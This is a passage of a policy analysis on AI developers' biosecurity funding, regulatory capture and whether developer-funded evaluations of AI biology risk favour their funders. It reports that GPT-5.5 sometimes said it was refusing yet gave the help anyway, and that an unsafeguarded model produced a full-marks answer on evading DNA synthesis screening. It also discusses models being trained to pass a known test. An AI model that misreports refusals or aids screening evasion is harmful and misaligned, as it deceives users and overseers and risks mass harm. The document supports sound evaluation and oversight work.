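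OpenAI's requests fit its definition. It wants governments to identify priorities, fund places to test AI tools, expand manufacturing capacity, buy technology faster and connect AI to the work of health and biodefence agencies. Faster buying and wider use of AI would help OpenAI sell its products. Spare vaccine manufacturing capacity would not obviously help sales, and every country would need it in a pandemic.

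OpenAI promises to control access to its own biology models, monitor their use and withdraw access when circumstances change. Approved users may not use the models for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. OpenAI also promises to support independent evaluations and help develop shared benchmarks, but it doesn't ask for a binding limit on any model. OpenAI would set or agree to all of these limits itself, and it could change them without a legislative vote.

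Amodei began from the same danger in 2023 and asked for tests that could block a model's release, so a developer worried about biology can ask for limits on itself. OpenAI chose to ask for other things in this document, though it might reasonably say that a plan for biodefence isn't the place to propose a licensing system.

Synthesis screening gets one passing mention, as part of building a broader biodefence system, and OpenAI doesn't ask governments to make it compulsory. In his earlier testimony, Amodei didn't mention screening and concentrated on computer chips, testing and the security of AI models. This is a little surprising if developers talk about biology to move the burden of regulation onto someone else, because DNA manufacturers would bear most of the cost of compulsory screening. An AI developer could support it at almost no expense to itself, so campaigning for it would be only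 weak evidence of the developer's sincerity.

### Federal bills and the charge of regulatory capture

Committees in the House of Representatives approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Members of Congress then produced stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

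Unlike California's law, the three bills would take the final decision away from developers. Anthropic supports some powers of this kind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" in November on using AI to build its successors, and that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. OpenAI's biodefence plan, published before the bills appeared, contains nothing comparable.

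Biology is no longer the main reason for the new proposals. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited that summer's accidents with AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. If a developer had funded biosecurity to keep legislators focused mainly on biology, that plan would no longer be working.

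David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, sees requests for federal rules as self-interested. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought it necessary and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, took his point to be that the companies don't need Washington's permission. The columnist Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic has a commercial reason to want regulation. Unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast, she writes, Anthropic "cannot afford for AI to lose its effective oligopoly".

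This is the theory of raising rivals' costs applied to AI. It is plausible for a licensing system but fits the state laws less well. California's full requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold legislators raised from $100 million. A company trying to burden small competitors would have wanted a lower threshold. The three federal bills could still have the effect Doescher fears if the regulator applied the same expensive procedure to every developer.

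The usual reply to Sacks is that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors who don't. A law that slowed them all would remove that disadvantage. This is a good reason to want a rule, but companies can also use it as an excuse to do nothing until the rule arrives. Steps such as Anthropic's 14-day limit are therefore useful evidence, though their value depends on how much work the limit delays.

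Anthropic's defenders can also point out that it has backed rules that would bind it. Its support for SB 53 is modest evidence, because the law mostly required what Anthropic was already doing, such as publishing a safety framework. Its 2023 request for pass-or-fail tests is better evidence, because those tests could have blocked its own models. Amodei said so when Anthropic was much smaller than Google or Microsoft and would have found the cost harder to bear.

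Anthropic could still have a commercial motive, since it might believe that its models would pass the tests and its competitors' would fail. Whether the charge of regulatory capture is fair depends on whether the tests would measure real danger. If they did, Anthropic would profit from being safer, which is roughly what a regulator should want. The critics would have a strong case if the tests mainly measured whether a company had the right paperwork.

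Sacks prefers product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Constantin notes that Europe also chose this route, with strict rules that start on 9 December 2026. Liability avoids giving a regulator the power to favour established companies. But a pandemic could bankrupt the developer, and victims can't sue until they have been harmed.

### Open and closed models

Critics also suspect that talk of biological weapons helps companies that keep their models on their own servers. The suspicion has a technical basis. A developer that controls access can refuse requests, watch for suspicious users and fix a safeguard that fails. Once someone has downloaded an open model, they can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Legislators who worry more about a single catastrophic misuse will therefore look less favorably on open models.

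Anthropic made this argument from the beginning. Amodei warned the Senate that bad actors could repurpose open models if the models became powerful enough, and the company's post the next day raised the same concern. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free alternatives threaten its business. According to Parekh, Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have been on opposite sides of a dispute over open models all year. Huang also has a commercial interest, because organisations that run their own models need chips.

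The enacted rules favour closed models less than the argument would suggest. California and New York don't ban open releases, and a developer can publish a model for download if its framework permits that. Both states treat unauthorised access to a model as a serious incident if someone dies or is injured, but people don't need unauthorised access to a model they can freely download. The European code exempts a developer from its commitment to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already available for download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little, and it spares closed developers the cost of that protection when open models are ahead.

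California's exclusion for publicly available information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model. A company can therefore defend its model by showing that a textbook contains the same instructions, but not by showing that a free model also provides them. This applies to developers of both open and closed models.

New York's original law would have been harder on open models. It would have required developers to test whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, and to withhold the model if that risk was unreasonable. Open models would have had more trouble meeting this standard because anyone who downloads them can modify them much more easily. New York dropped these provisions after pressure from the industry. Stressing biological risk has therefore helped closed models little in the laws passed so far,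 though it could still help them in future laws, especially under a licensing system.

### A hidden sponsor in child safety

The debate over children's use of AI offers a clearer case of a developer using other groups' credibility. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked activist groups around the United States to endorse policy proposals. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition and OpenAI was funding it, according to Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, which drew on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. Some organisers said nobody had told them this, and at least two groups withdrew their support.

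The article describes endorsements, although its headline suggests that OpenAI had been paying for the groups' own work. The coalition's proposals closely resembled California legislation that OpenAI had backed and that, according to Wilkins, would have protected AI companies from liability. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group FairPlay for Kids, declined to join after learning of OpenAI's role. He wanted parents, campaigners and public health professionals to decide how to regulate AI, without OpenAI's involvement.

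The coalition resembles the pattern in *Hall of Mirrors*, in which officials hear a company's concerns from a nonprofit without knowing that the company gave it money. But it goes further, because OpenAI's lawyers created the organisation and even the endorsers did not know of the company's role. A legislator would have known that child safety groups liked the proposals, but not that a company the proposals would regulate had written to those groups through an intermediary, or that some groups might have refused to endorse them had they known.

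No similar case has come to light in biosecurity. OpenAI and its Foundation announced the grants to NTI and SecureBio under their own names, and both recipients had existed long before then. NTI must engage with OpenAI's policy proposals in its project, but this requirement was stated openly in the call for applications.

The nearest parallel is Gryphon, which worked for Anthropic and then told senators how dangerous models might become. Casagrande disclosed that Anthropic had approached the firm, and he praised the attention AI companies were giving to the problem. His statement does not include Gryphon's earnings, which would have helped the senators judge how much the firm depended on developers. Amodei had called the outside experts "world-class" in his testimony without naming them, so anyone who read only that testimony could not have looked up who they were or who else paid them.

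## Whether funded evaluations and trials favour their funders

Developers have paid for a growing body of evidence about their own models, including Gryphon's tests for Anthropic. Reviews of drug trials give a reason to distrust such evidence. But a drug company always wants its trials to show that its drug works, whereas an AI developer can gain whether its model is found to be safe or dangerous.

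### Why a developer might want either answer

A low estimate of biological risk lets a developer release a model sooner and spend less on safeguards. A high estimate publicises the model's knowledge and strengthens the case for rules that may cost competitors more. It can also earn praise, as when NTI listed OpenAI's decision to rate ChatGPT agent "High" in biology "even without definitive evidence" as one of the company's best practices.

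A study biased towards a low estimate might give volunteers too little time, or no practice in using a model. It might use a test so easy that an old model and a better new one get the same score, or treat a refusal to answer as a sign of ignorance. A study biased towards a high estimate might compare the model with people who can't look anything up, count refusals as correct answers, or present exam results as a measure of laboratory skill. Researchers can also make most of these choices for honest reasons. For example, counting refusals as correct is a sensible precaution if someone might later remove the safeguards.

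The likelier direction of bias depends on which rating is in doubt. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025 and already has safeguards to match, so it loses little by giving another model that rating. A Critical rating could require it to stop developing the model. A self-interested OpenAI would therefore accept weak evidence for High and demand strong evidence for Critical. However, an honest company would report the same ratings if its models knew a lot of biology but couldn't yet design a new pathogen.

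### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of uplift that was unusually large for the time. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned some people in each group to use only the internet, and the rest to use both the internet and GPT-4, its best model at the time. The biologists who were given GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Gryphon helped design the written tasks, which covered the stages of a biological attack.

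GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this mild uplift and said it wasn't statistically significant.

Critics disputed OpenAI's claim about statistical significance. OpenAI had compared the groups on several measures, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. OpenAI therefore used a stricter cut-off, but acknowledged that the biologists' gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had made only that comparison. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the stricter cut-off was inappropriate and had obscured a worrying result.

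Marcus's criticism was reasonable, because a stricter cut-off prevents false alarms but can miss real effects, and in a safety study a missed danger is usually the worse mistake. Still, the correction is standard, and OpenAI published the figures that its critics used against it. RAND, which isn't an AI developer, also reported that month that teams planning attacks on paper did not do significantly better with a chatbot than without one. Both results are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4.

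### The laboratory trial of novices

Laboratory work demands manual skill that written plans leave out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and offered them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together simulated the work of making a virus, without using a dangerous pathogen. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and the other 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

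The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Its members also tended to get further before they failed. In an unplanned pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range, 0.74 to 2.62, included both a slight hindrance and a large benefit.

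The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer could accurately quote the main result as reassurance, and a campaigner for strict rules could just as accurately quote the figure of 1.4.

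Developers helped pay for the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. The other funders were Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Hong and colleagues thanked employees of six developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for help designing and running the study.

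The trial nevertheless had strong protection against a biased result. Hong and colleagues registered the main measure before they started, and an independent statistician assigned the groups. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from. Because of this blinding, when the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the study had ended, they couldn't tell which group would benefit. They also tested only whether models helped, which makes a benefit easier to detect than testing for effects in both directions.

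None of this protects against a convenient choice of question. Trained biologists might have got more out of the models than novices, who may not recognise a wrong answer. Four hours of instruction in using models may have been too little, and models have improved since. These choices would tend to lower the estimate, but switching off the safety filters would tend to raise it, so the design as a whole doesn't obviously suit developers.

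Another study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had much more alarming results. Volunteers answered questions and wrote code at a computer. Those with language models got over 17 percent right, compared with about 5 percent for those with ordinary internet access. On a virology test written by SecureBio, the scores were 27.7 and 5.1 percent.

Both studies could be accurate, because finding an answer is easier than carrying out an experiment by hand. A funder could therefore pay for the computer test to get a frightening number, or for the laboratory trial to get a calming one. Drug companies gain a similar advantage when they test their drugs against weak competitors.

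An independent trial would be the best check on the Active Site result, but nobody had published one of similar size when the result came out in February 2026. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare and either short or limited to ten people or fewer. One source they cite is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute is publicly funded, but it too depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

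### SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.5

Developers also pay evaluators directly. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for testing GPT-5.5, and SecureBio published detailed findings. SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's automatic filters for biological content switched off.

The model did very well on written tests. It scored 52.0 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and beat every human expert who had taken it. It also did well on tasks that required software tools, though it didn't surpass the best earlier models. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning it and found that it usually steered dangerous conversations towards generalities. They thought this would probably make it less useful to novices, but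 that it might still help experienced people plan.

The most awkward finding for OpenAI was that the model sometimes said it was refusing but gave the help anyway. In a set of nine protein-design tasks, it often declined, offered a safer alternative and then gave an answer that met many of the original requirements. On one task it stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks. SecureBio saw the same pattern in a second set of tasks and in the biologists' conversations. Counting refusals alone would therefore have overstated how well the safeguards worked.

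SecureBio acknowledged that it hadn't systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. It also acknowledged that it couldn't say how accurately the released product would refuse dangerous requests, because the filters were off.

The report is good evidence that OpenAI's payment didn't stop SecureBio from reporting failures. It is weaker evidence that the payment had no effect, because we can't know what SecureBio would have written with other funding. SecureBio called the refusals "relatively robust" in its summary, where a harsher evaluator might have started with the failures. Its choice could reflect a slight bias towards OpenAI or a fair reading of mixed results.

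### Later tests of OpenAI's models

SecureBio still criticises OpenAI's safeguards. The most damaging figure in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* came from a test after the model's limited release in June 2026. The model refused 66 percent of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused more than 90 percent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in September, reports that Astra set a record on the virology test. But Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about dangerous human pathogens, and six percentage points lower on rare specialist knowledge. A version without safeguards produced the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading synthesis screening, though SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the approach would work in practice. An evaluator trying to please its client would probably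 have produced more consistent results, whether the client wanted high scores or low ones.

SecureBio's next assessment led OpenAI to change the model before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with OpenAI's filters off, refused only 2.1 percent of requests to help evade screening, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and a week later OpenAI supplied updated versions, including one that refused every request even without the filters. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

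| Model | Score on the virology test | Main finding about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52 percent | Some refusals still contained useful help |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54 percent | Refused 66 percent of high-risk prompts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58 percent | Refused all requests to evade screening, even with filters off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61 percent | With filters off, refused 2 percent of requests to evade screening, then all of them after an update |

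The scores leave out questions that a model refused to answer. Human experts average about 22 percent on the same test.

OpenAI's response to the finding about GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that it wanted to know about problems, but the evidence isn't strong because the fix seems to have been quick. The versions with OpenAI's full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the fix added a second layer of protection rather than correcting a failure in the released product. The perfect score after the update may also overstate the improvement, because a developer that knows which test its model failed can train the model to pass that test without making it much safer elsewhere.

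### SecureBio's rules on conflicts of interest

SecureBio publishes the principles it follows in every assessment. It asks companies to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no money for others, and it promises to disclose which arrangement applied. It rejects funding that depends on the results and doesn't let developers control its research, including its methods and conclusions.

Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also withholds details that might help an attacker, and says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

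Other rules make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass SecureBio's tests. SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest. It gives developers only overall scores, so they can't identify which questions a model got wrong, and it forbids them to train on any of its tests.

SecureBio publishes its own reports so that nobody takes its findings out of context. The GPT-6 Astra system card shows why this is useful. OpenAI said in the section on biological capabilities that SecureBio had tested refusals, but gave only the results on what the model could do. That was natural in a section about capabilities, but someone who relied on that section would not have learned what SecureBio found about the safeguards.

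Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, has a stricter rule on funding from the organisations it evaluates. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, it generally charges them a fair market price but accepts no separate grants or investments from them. SecureBio's detection team has a grant from the OpenAI Foundation. Apollo's rule might allow this, because the Foundation and the company are separate organisations, but the Foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares.

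No policy of this kind can remove an evaluator's interest in being hired again. A ban on payment by results covers only the current contract, and the developer can choose someone else next time without giving a reason. An evaluator with three equally large clients would lose a third of its fees if one left, and its staff would know this without being told.

### How payment can set norms without biasing a result

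Developers can also shape what counts as evidence, which would matter even if every evaluator were honest. OpenAI decides which biological tests count towards its ratings. For GPT-6 Astra it used four tests for the High rating and four for Critical, three of them new. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes more new tests from two months later. For one of them, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model which hypotheses the results would support.

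Developers need new tests as models become too capable for the old ones, but a company that can replace its tests can also drop one that gives inconvenient results. OpenAI retired two tests for the Critical rating when it released the Astra results. Astra had done badly on both, so retiring them didn't hide an alarming score. OpenAI also explained what was wrong with them. In one, some versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from the name of a computer variable.

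OpenAI is considering a more consequential change to the tests for the High rating. Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI may retire two of those three because they have become too easy. Without replacements, Astra would have one pass and one fail, which would look like much weaker support for the rating.

OpenAI also chooses the pass marks. On one of the High tests, Astra answered 63 percent of questions correctly, below the pass mark of 80 percent. It passed only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90 percent. This cautious rule makes the model look more dangerous.

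The pass marks for Critical are harder to justify from human performance, because no group of experts routinely does the tasks. OpenAI based the new ones on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. Astra came closest on the one test OpenAI had kept from before, scoring 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600, so it would have passed if the mark had been 0.5. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the higher mark to prevent this, and Astra fell well short on the other three tests, but no outside body had to approve any of the four marks.

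OpenAI also says that laboratory trials "may ultimately change" its High rating. The developers' industry body partly funded the novice trial. Such trials could therefore help a developer justify removing expensive safeguards, even if the research was sound and the funders never interfered, though they could equally give it a reason to keep them.

Developers also exert control by deciding what access evaluators get. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for a week. It delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after receiving the model, and OpenAI released the model four days later. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. The institute's public funding did not prevent this, because OpenAI still controlled the schedule and the model.

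Evaluators have more freedom once a model is on sale. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of how models from ten developers respond to 542 dangerous and harmless prompts. Most models' results were steady over the first month, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 percent to 57 percent. Such tests can catch changes that a pre-release report would miss. However, they come too late to prevent a bad release, and outsiders usually can't buy a version without safeguards to test what information the model can provide.

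Finally, a test can become a standard because the organisation behind it has grown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used versions of SecureBio's virology test in 2025. SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological evaluations to support the EU's AI Act. SecureBio already had a contract from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. A developer that pays for SecureBio's assessments therefore also supports an organisation that helps regulators decide what to measure.

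This doesn't mean that developers bought the standard. *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, for a study of how a group of experts performs on the virology test. Open Philanthropy had also recommended $4 million over three years for SecureBio's general costs. Governments also had good reason to choose the test's authors, since few other organisations have comparable experience.

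### What independent reviews of the reports found

Outsiders can judge these choices only if developers describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of what developers should disclose about written chemical and biological tests. It includes how many questions a test has, how human experts scored, which safeguards were on and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

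Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers had written them before the checklist existed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. No developer gave an example question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what result would prove its conclusion wrong.

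The last omission matters most for a company that could gain from either a high or a low score. If a developer says beforehand that a score above 50 percent would mean stronger safeguards, it can't later call 55 percent harmless or present 45 percent as a sign of frightening ability. Without such a commitment, it can choose the interpretation after seeing the score.

OpenAI gave o3 an easier form of the virology test, in which the model had to pick a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59 percent. When SecureBio required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. The easier form had made o3 look more capable but hidden its improvement over o1. SecureBio recommended the harder form only after OpenAI had published its report, and OpenAI used that form for GPT-6 Astra.

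Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Leaving out the comparison made the results look less worrying, though that may not be why Google DeepMind left it out.

Developers have a fair argument for withholding some details of their tests, because a full description might help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure to balance that risk against the benefits of openness. The proposal grew out of the Forum's discussions with experts and reflects its member companies' early thinking. The Forum, which is the companies' industry body, also helped fund the largest laboratory trial, so it has a role in both funding such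 work and suggesting what outsiders should learn about it.

The reviewers come from the same small field. Two SecureBio employees helped write the checklist, and Luca Righetti worked on the checklist, the review and the novice trial. Such overlap is hard to avoid when few people have the expertise, and Reed and colleagues criticised all three companies despite it. But a shared mistake, such as relying too much on written tests, could go unnoticed through several rounds of apparently independent review. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a longer academic review of that problem.

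### What so few studies can show

The Cochrane reviewers could detect a funding effect in medicine because they had thousands of trials to compare. Suppose 64 percent of developer-funded studies in AI biosecurity favoured developers, against 50 percent of other studies, about the same gap as in medicine. Researchers would need roughly 190 studies of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap. With three of each, even a perfect split would prove little, because if three of the six studies were reassuring, there would be a one in 20 chance that they were the three developers had funded, even if funding had no effect.

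The studies are also hard to divide into developer-funded and independent groups. Both developers and two charities funded the novice trial, and SecureBio has received support from Open Philanthropy as well as fees from OpenAI. Since a developer might welcome either result, careful researchers could also disagree about which studies favoured their funder.

SecureBio has financial ties to OpenAI, but its reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol include findings that embarrass the company. This refutes the claim that evaluators with such ties never publish embarrassing findings. The reports can't show how often developers avoid evaluators they expect to be harsh, because tests that never take place produce no reports.

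In a better comparison, paid and unpaid evaluators would test the same version of a model with the same settings. If the paid evaluators were consistently more lenient, or consistently more alarmed, across a dozen models, that would be strong evidence that payment affects findings. OpenAI lists biological evaluations of GPT-5.5 by both SecureBio and CAISI, which is close to this arrangement. But CAISI has also hired SecureBio to develop evaluations, so agreement between them might partly reflect shared methods.

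## What one recipient says about taking the money

Jeff Kaufman, who leads SecureBio's detection division, wrote about accepting the money in *Thoughts on Taking OpenAI Foundation Funding* (2026), on the day SecureBio announced its $17.2 million grant. He thought the grant would do far more good than harm, but he explained how it could do harm and later debated a reader who objected to it.

### What the grant pays for

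Metagenomic sequencing starts with sewage, which carries traces of thousands of people, or with nasal swabs, where respiratory viruses usually make up a larger share of the material. Technicians extract the genetic material and prepare it as short fragments. A machine reads each fragment from both ends, producing a "read pair". Software compares the reads with known genomes and flags suspicious reads, such as one that joins part of a known virus to a sequence that doesn't belong there.

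The machine reads everything, and most of it is harmless, so finding something rare takes an enormous number of reads. SecureBio plans to reach an average of 80 billion read pairs a week. If one in every ten billion read pairs came from a new virus, 80 billion would include about eight from the virus, while one billion would probably include none.

SecureBio expects to get from fourteen days to three mostly through better organisation rather than new science. It will transport samples faster, automate their preparation, and change its software to make better use of short bursts of extra computing power. It will also extend swab sampling to three more cities, check that the system doesn't systematically miss any class of virus, and hire consultants to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit.

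The plan covers one year, and SecureBio says that protecting a whole country would cost much more. *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes that the United States spend up to $100 million a year on a federal system. The grant is about a sixth of that. It is also five times the $3.43 million that Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio Nucleic Acid Observatory* records for the same programme, so the detection division has a strong reason to hope that the OpenAI Foundation will renew its support.

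### From a first call to the award

In May 2025 Kaufman met Yo Shavit, who worked on national security policy at OpenAI and was thinking about how to prepare for models that could seriously help attackers cause a pandemic. When Kaufman shared his notes from a call with Shavit, his team mostly replied that OpenAI could begin by "not making models that can do that". Kaufman thought this was fair in many ways, because OpenAI was worsening several of the problems SecureBio works on. But other developers were moving quickly too, so he believed the world would need better defences even if OpenAI stopped.

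Over the next few months Shavit introduced him to Zaremba, and both men left the company for the Foundation, where the talks continued. By April 2026 the Foundation had given very positive signals but no answer. It made the award in August.

This history makes the Foundation look less separate from the company than the grant announcement suggests. The discussions began with a company employee in a policy job and continued at the Foundation after he moved there. That doesn't mean the company directed the grant, since he may simply have brought his own interests with him.

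The recipient may also have influenced the donor. While the Foundation was still finalising its first resilience grants, Zaremba wrote that it would prioritise "pathogen-agnostic" biosecurity, and thanked Shavit among others in the acknowledgements. SecureBio uses the same term for its own method, but other people in the field use it too, so the match is weak evidence. Still, a new funder could easily have learned what to fund from a year of conversations with people who wanted funding.

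### What an interested witness can establish

Kaufman's division received the money, so he is more reliable on some points than on others. He is a good source for facts that Shavit, Zaremba or his own colleagues could contradict, such as the order of events and the terms of the grant. He is also believable when he reports something awkward, like his team's first reaction. He can report that Shavit was clear about not wanting to influence SecureBio's evaluations of AI models, but he can't know why each of the Foundation's directors approved the grant, or what OpenAI would have done without it.

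Even Kaufman's admissions call for some caution, because critics would have raised most of these weaknesses anyway and an author who raises them first looks fair. His replies to readers after the announcement are better evidence that the grant had not stopped him from criticising OpenAI. He agreed that OpenAI had been reckless. He said its handling of the Hugging Face break-in had mostly not changed his opinion, but only because he already expected such behaviour. When a reader asked about campaigning for compulsory inspections or a slowdown, he called that work very important and said he gave more than half of his income to fund work like it.

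His account is weaker evidence of how free the AI division feels. He wrote that its staff had repeatedly encouraged him to take the grant because they didn't expect it to affect their work. But they were answering a colleague who wanted the money, and he acknowledged that he was the wrong person to say how comfortable evaluators feel about criticising AI companies.

Friendly statements by other recipients are harder to interpret. Teran, writing as a consultant to NTI, praised OpenAI's "thoughtful, proactive approach" in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* when the product came out in July 2025. OpenAI had not yet invited grant applications, and it announced NTI's grant more than a year later. The grant can't have caused the praise, but someone who found the article after the grant might suspect that OpenAI had paid for it. A recipient's praise is therefore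 poor evidence of influence unless one knows what the recipient said before any money was on offer.

### The protections and the hope of renewal

SecureBio keeps the grant in a separate account and charges only detection expenses to it. SecureBio wanted this restriction, and the Foundation required it. The detection and AI divisions have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables, and nobody in Kaufman's division reviews the evaluations of AI models before publication. Kaufman told the head of the AI division that evaluators should not consider whether a finding might cost the detection team future funding. He says the Foundation asked to review SecureBio's policies to make sure they were strong enough.

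These rules would make it hard for the Foundation to give the evaluators instructions, but they can't fully separate the money. If SecureBio would otherwise have spent $1 million of unrestricted donations on detection, the grant frees that million for other work, including evaluating AI models. The two divisions also share a name, and the evaluators would know if their colleagues in detection were about to lose their division's largest grant.

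Kaufman himself asks whether the evaluators might soften their criticism to improve the detection team's chances of another grant. A reader argued that the Foundation would have shown more respect for SecureBio's independence by funding it for several years. Kaufman replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year, and that this might have been a strategic mistake. Annual grants would require four renewal decisions over four years, instead of the one required by a four-year grant.

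His best evidence that the evaluators resisted this temptation is that they published their criticisms of GPT-5.5 while the AI division's leaders knew the Foundation was still deciding on the grant. They have also criticised OpenAI since the award, as in SecureBio's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Kaufman worries more about evaluators gradually becoming lenient without being asked. This would probably affect a report's emphasis before it affected the data. For example, he called GPT-5.5's safeguards "illusory" on some tests, which is much harsher than the "relatively robust" in SecureBio's summary, though the two phrases describe different parts of the assessment. An evaluator could start choosing the milder kind of phrase slightly more often without noticing.

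He asks readers to speak up if SecureBio publishes anything unfairly kind to OpenAI or Anthropic, or unfairly harsh because it is overcorrecting. Few readers could do this well, since they can't test unreleased models. He also promises to speak out, and resign if necessary, if anyone uses detection funding to put pressure on the evaluators. A reader objected that someone with fewer scruples would replace him. That may be so, but a public resignation would still warn everyone who relies on SecureBio's reports. The promise is less useful against drift, because drift involves no threat for him to expose.

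Kaufman thinks the fees that developers pay for evaluations are a closer tie than this grant. He worries most that developers decide who may test their models and on what terms. In a report on GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before the award, SecureBio criticised the model's refusals but also thanked OpenAI for the opportunity to test it and said it looked forward to more work with developers. Such remarks are ordinary politeness, but an evaluator that needs permission for its next test also has an incentive to make them. Kaufman would like governments to require developers to give evaluators access and to set rules on conflicts of interest. He doubts that such rules would forbid a grant like this one.

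### Whether better detection could weaken safeguards

Kaufman also worried at first that OpenAI would treat the funding as a substitute for its own safeguards and weaken them. He thinks this effect is real but small compared with the reputational, legal and moral pressure on developers to invest in safeguards. Faster detection would limit only part of the damage from an attack, and it addresses only one of several ways biology could cause mass harm.

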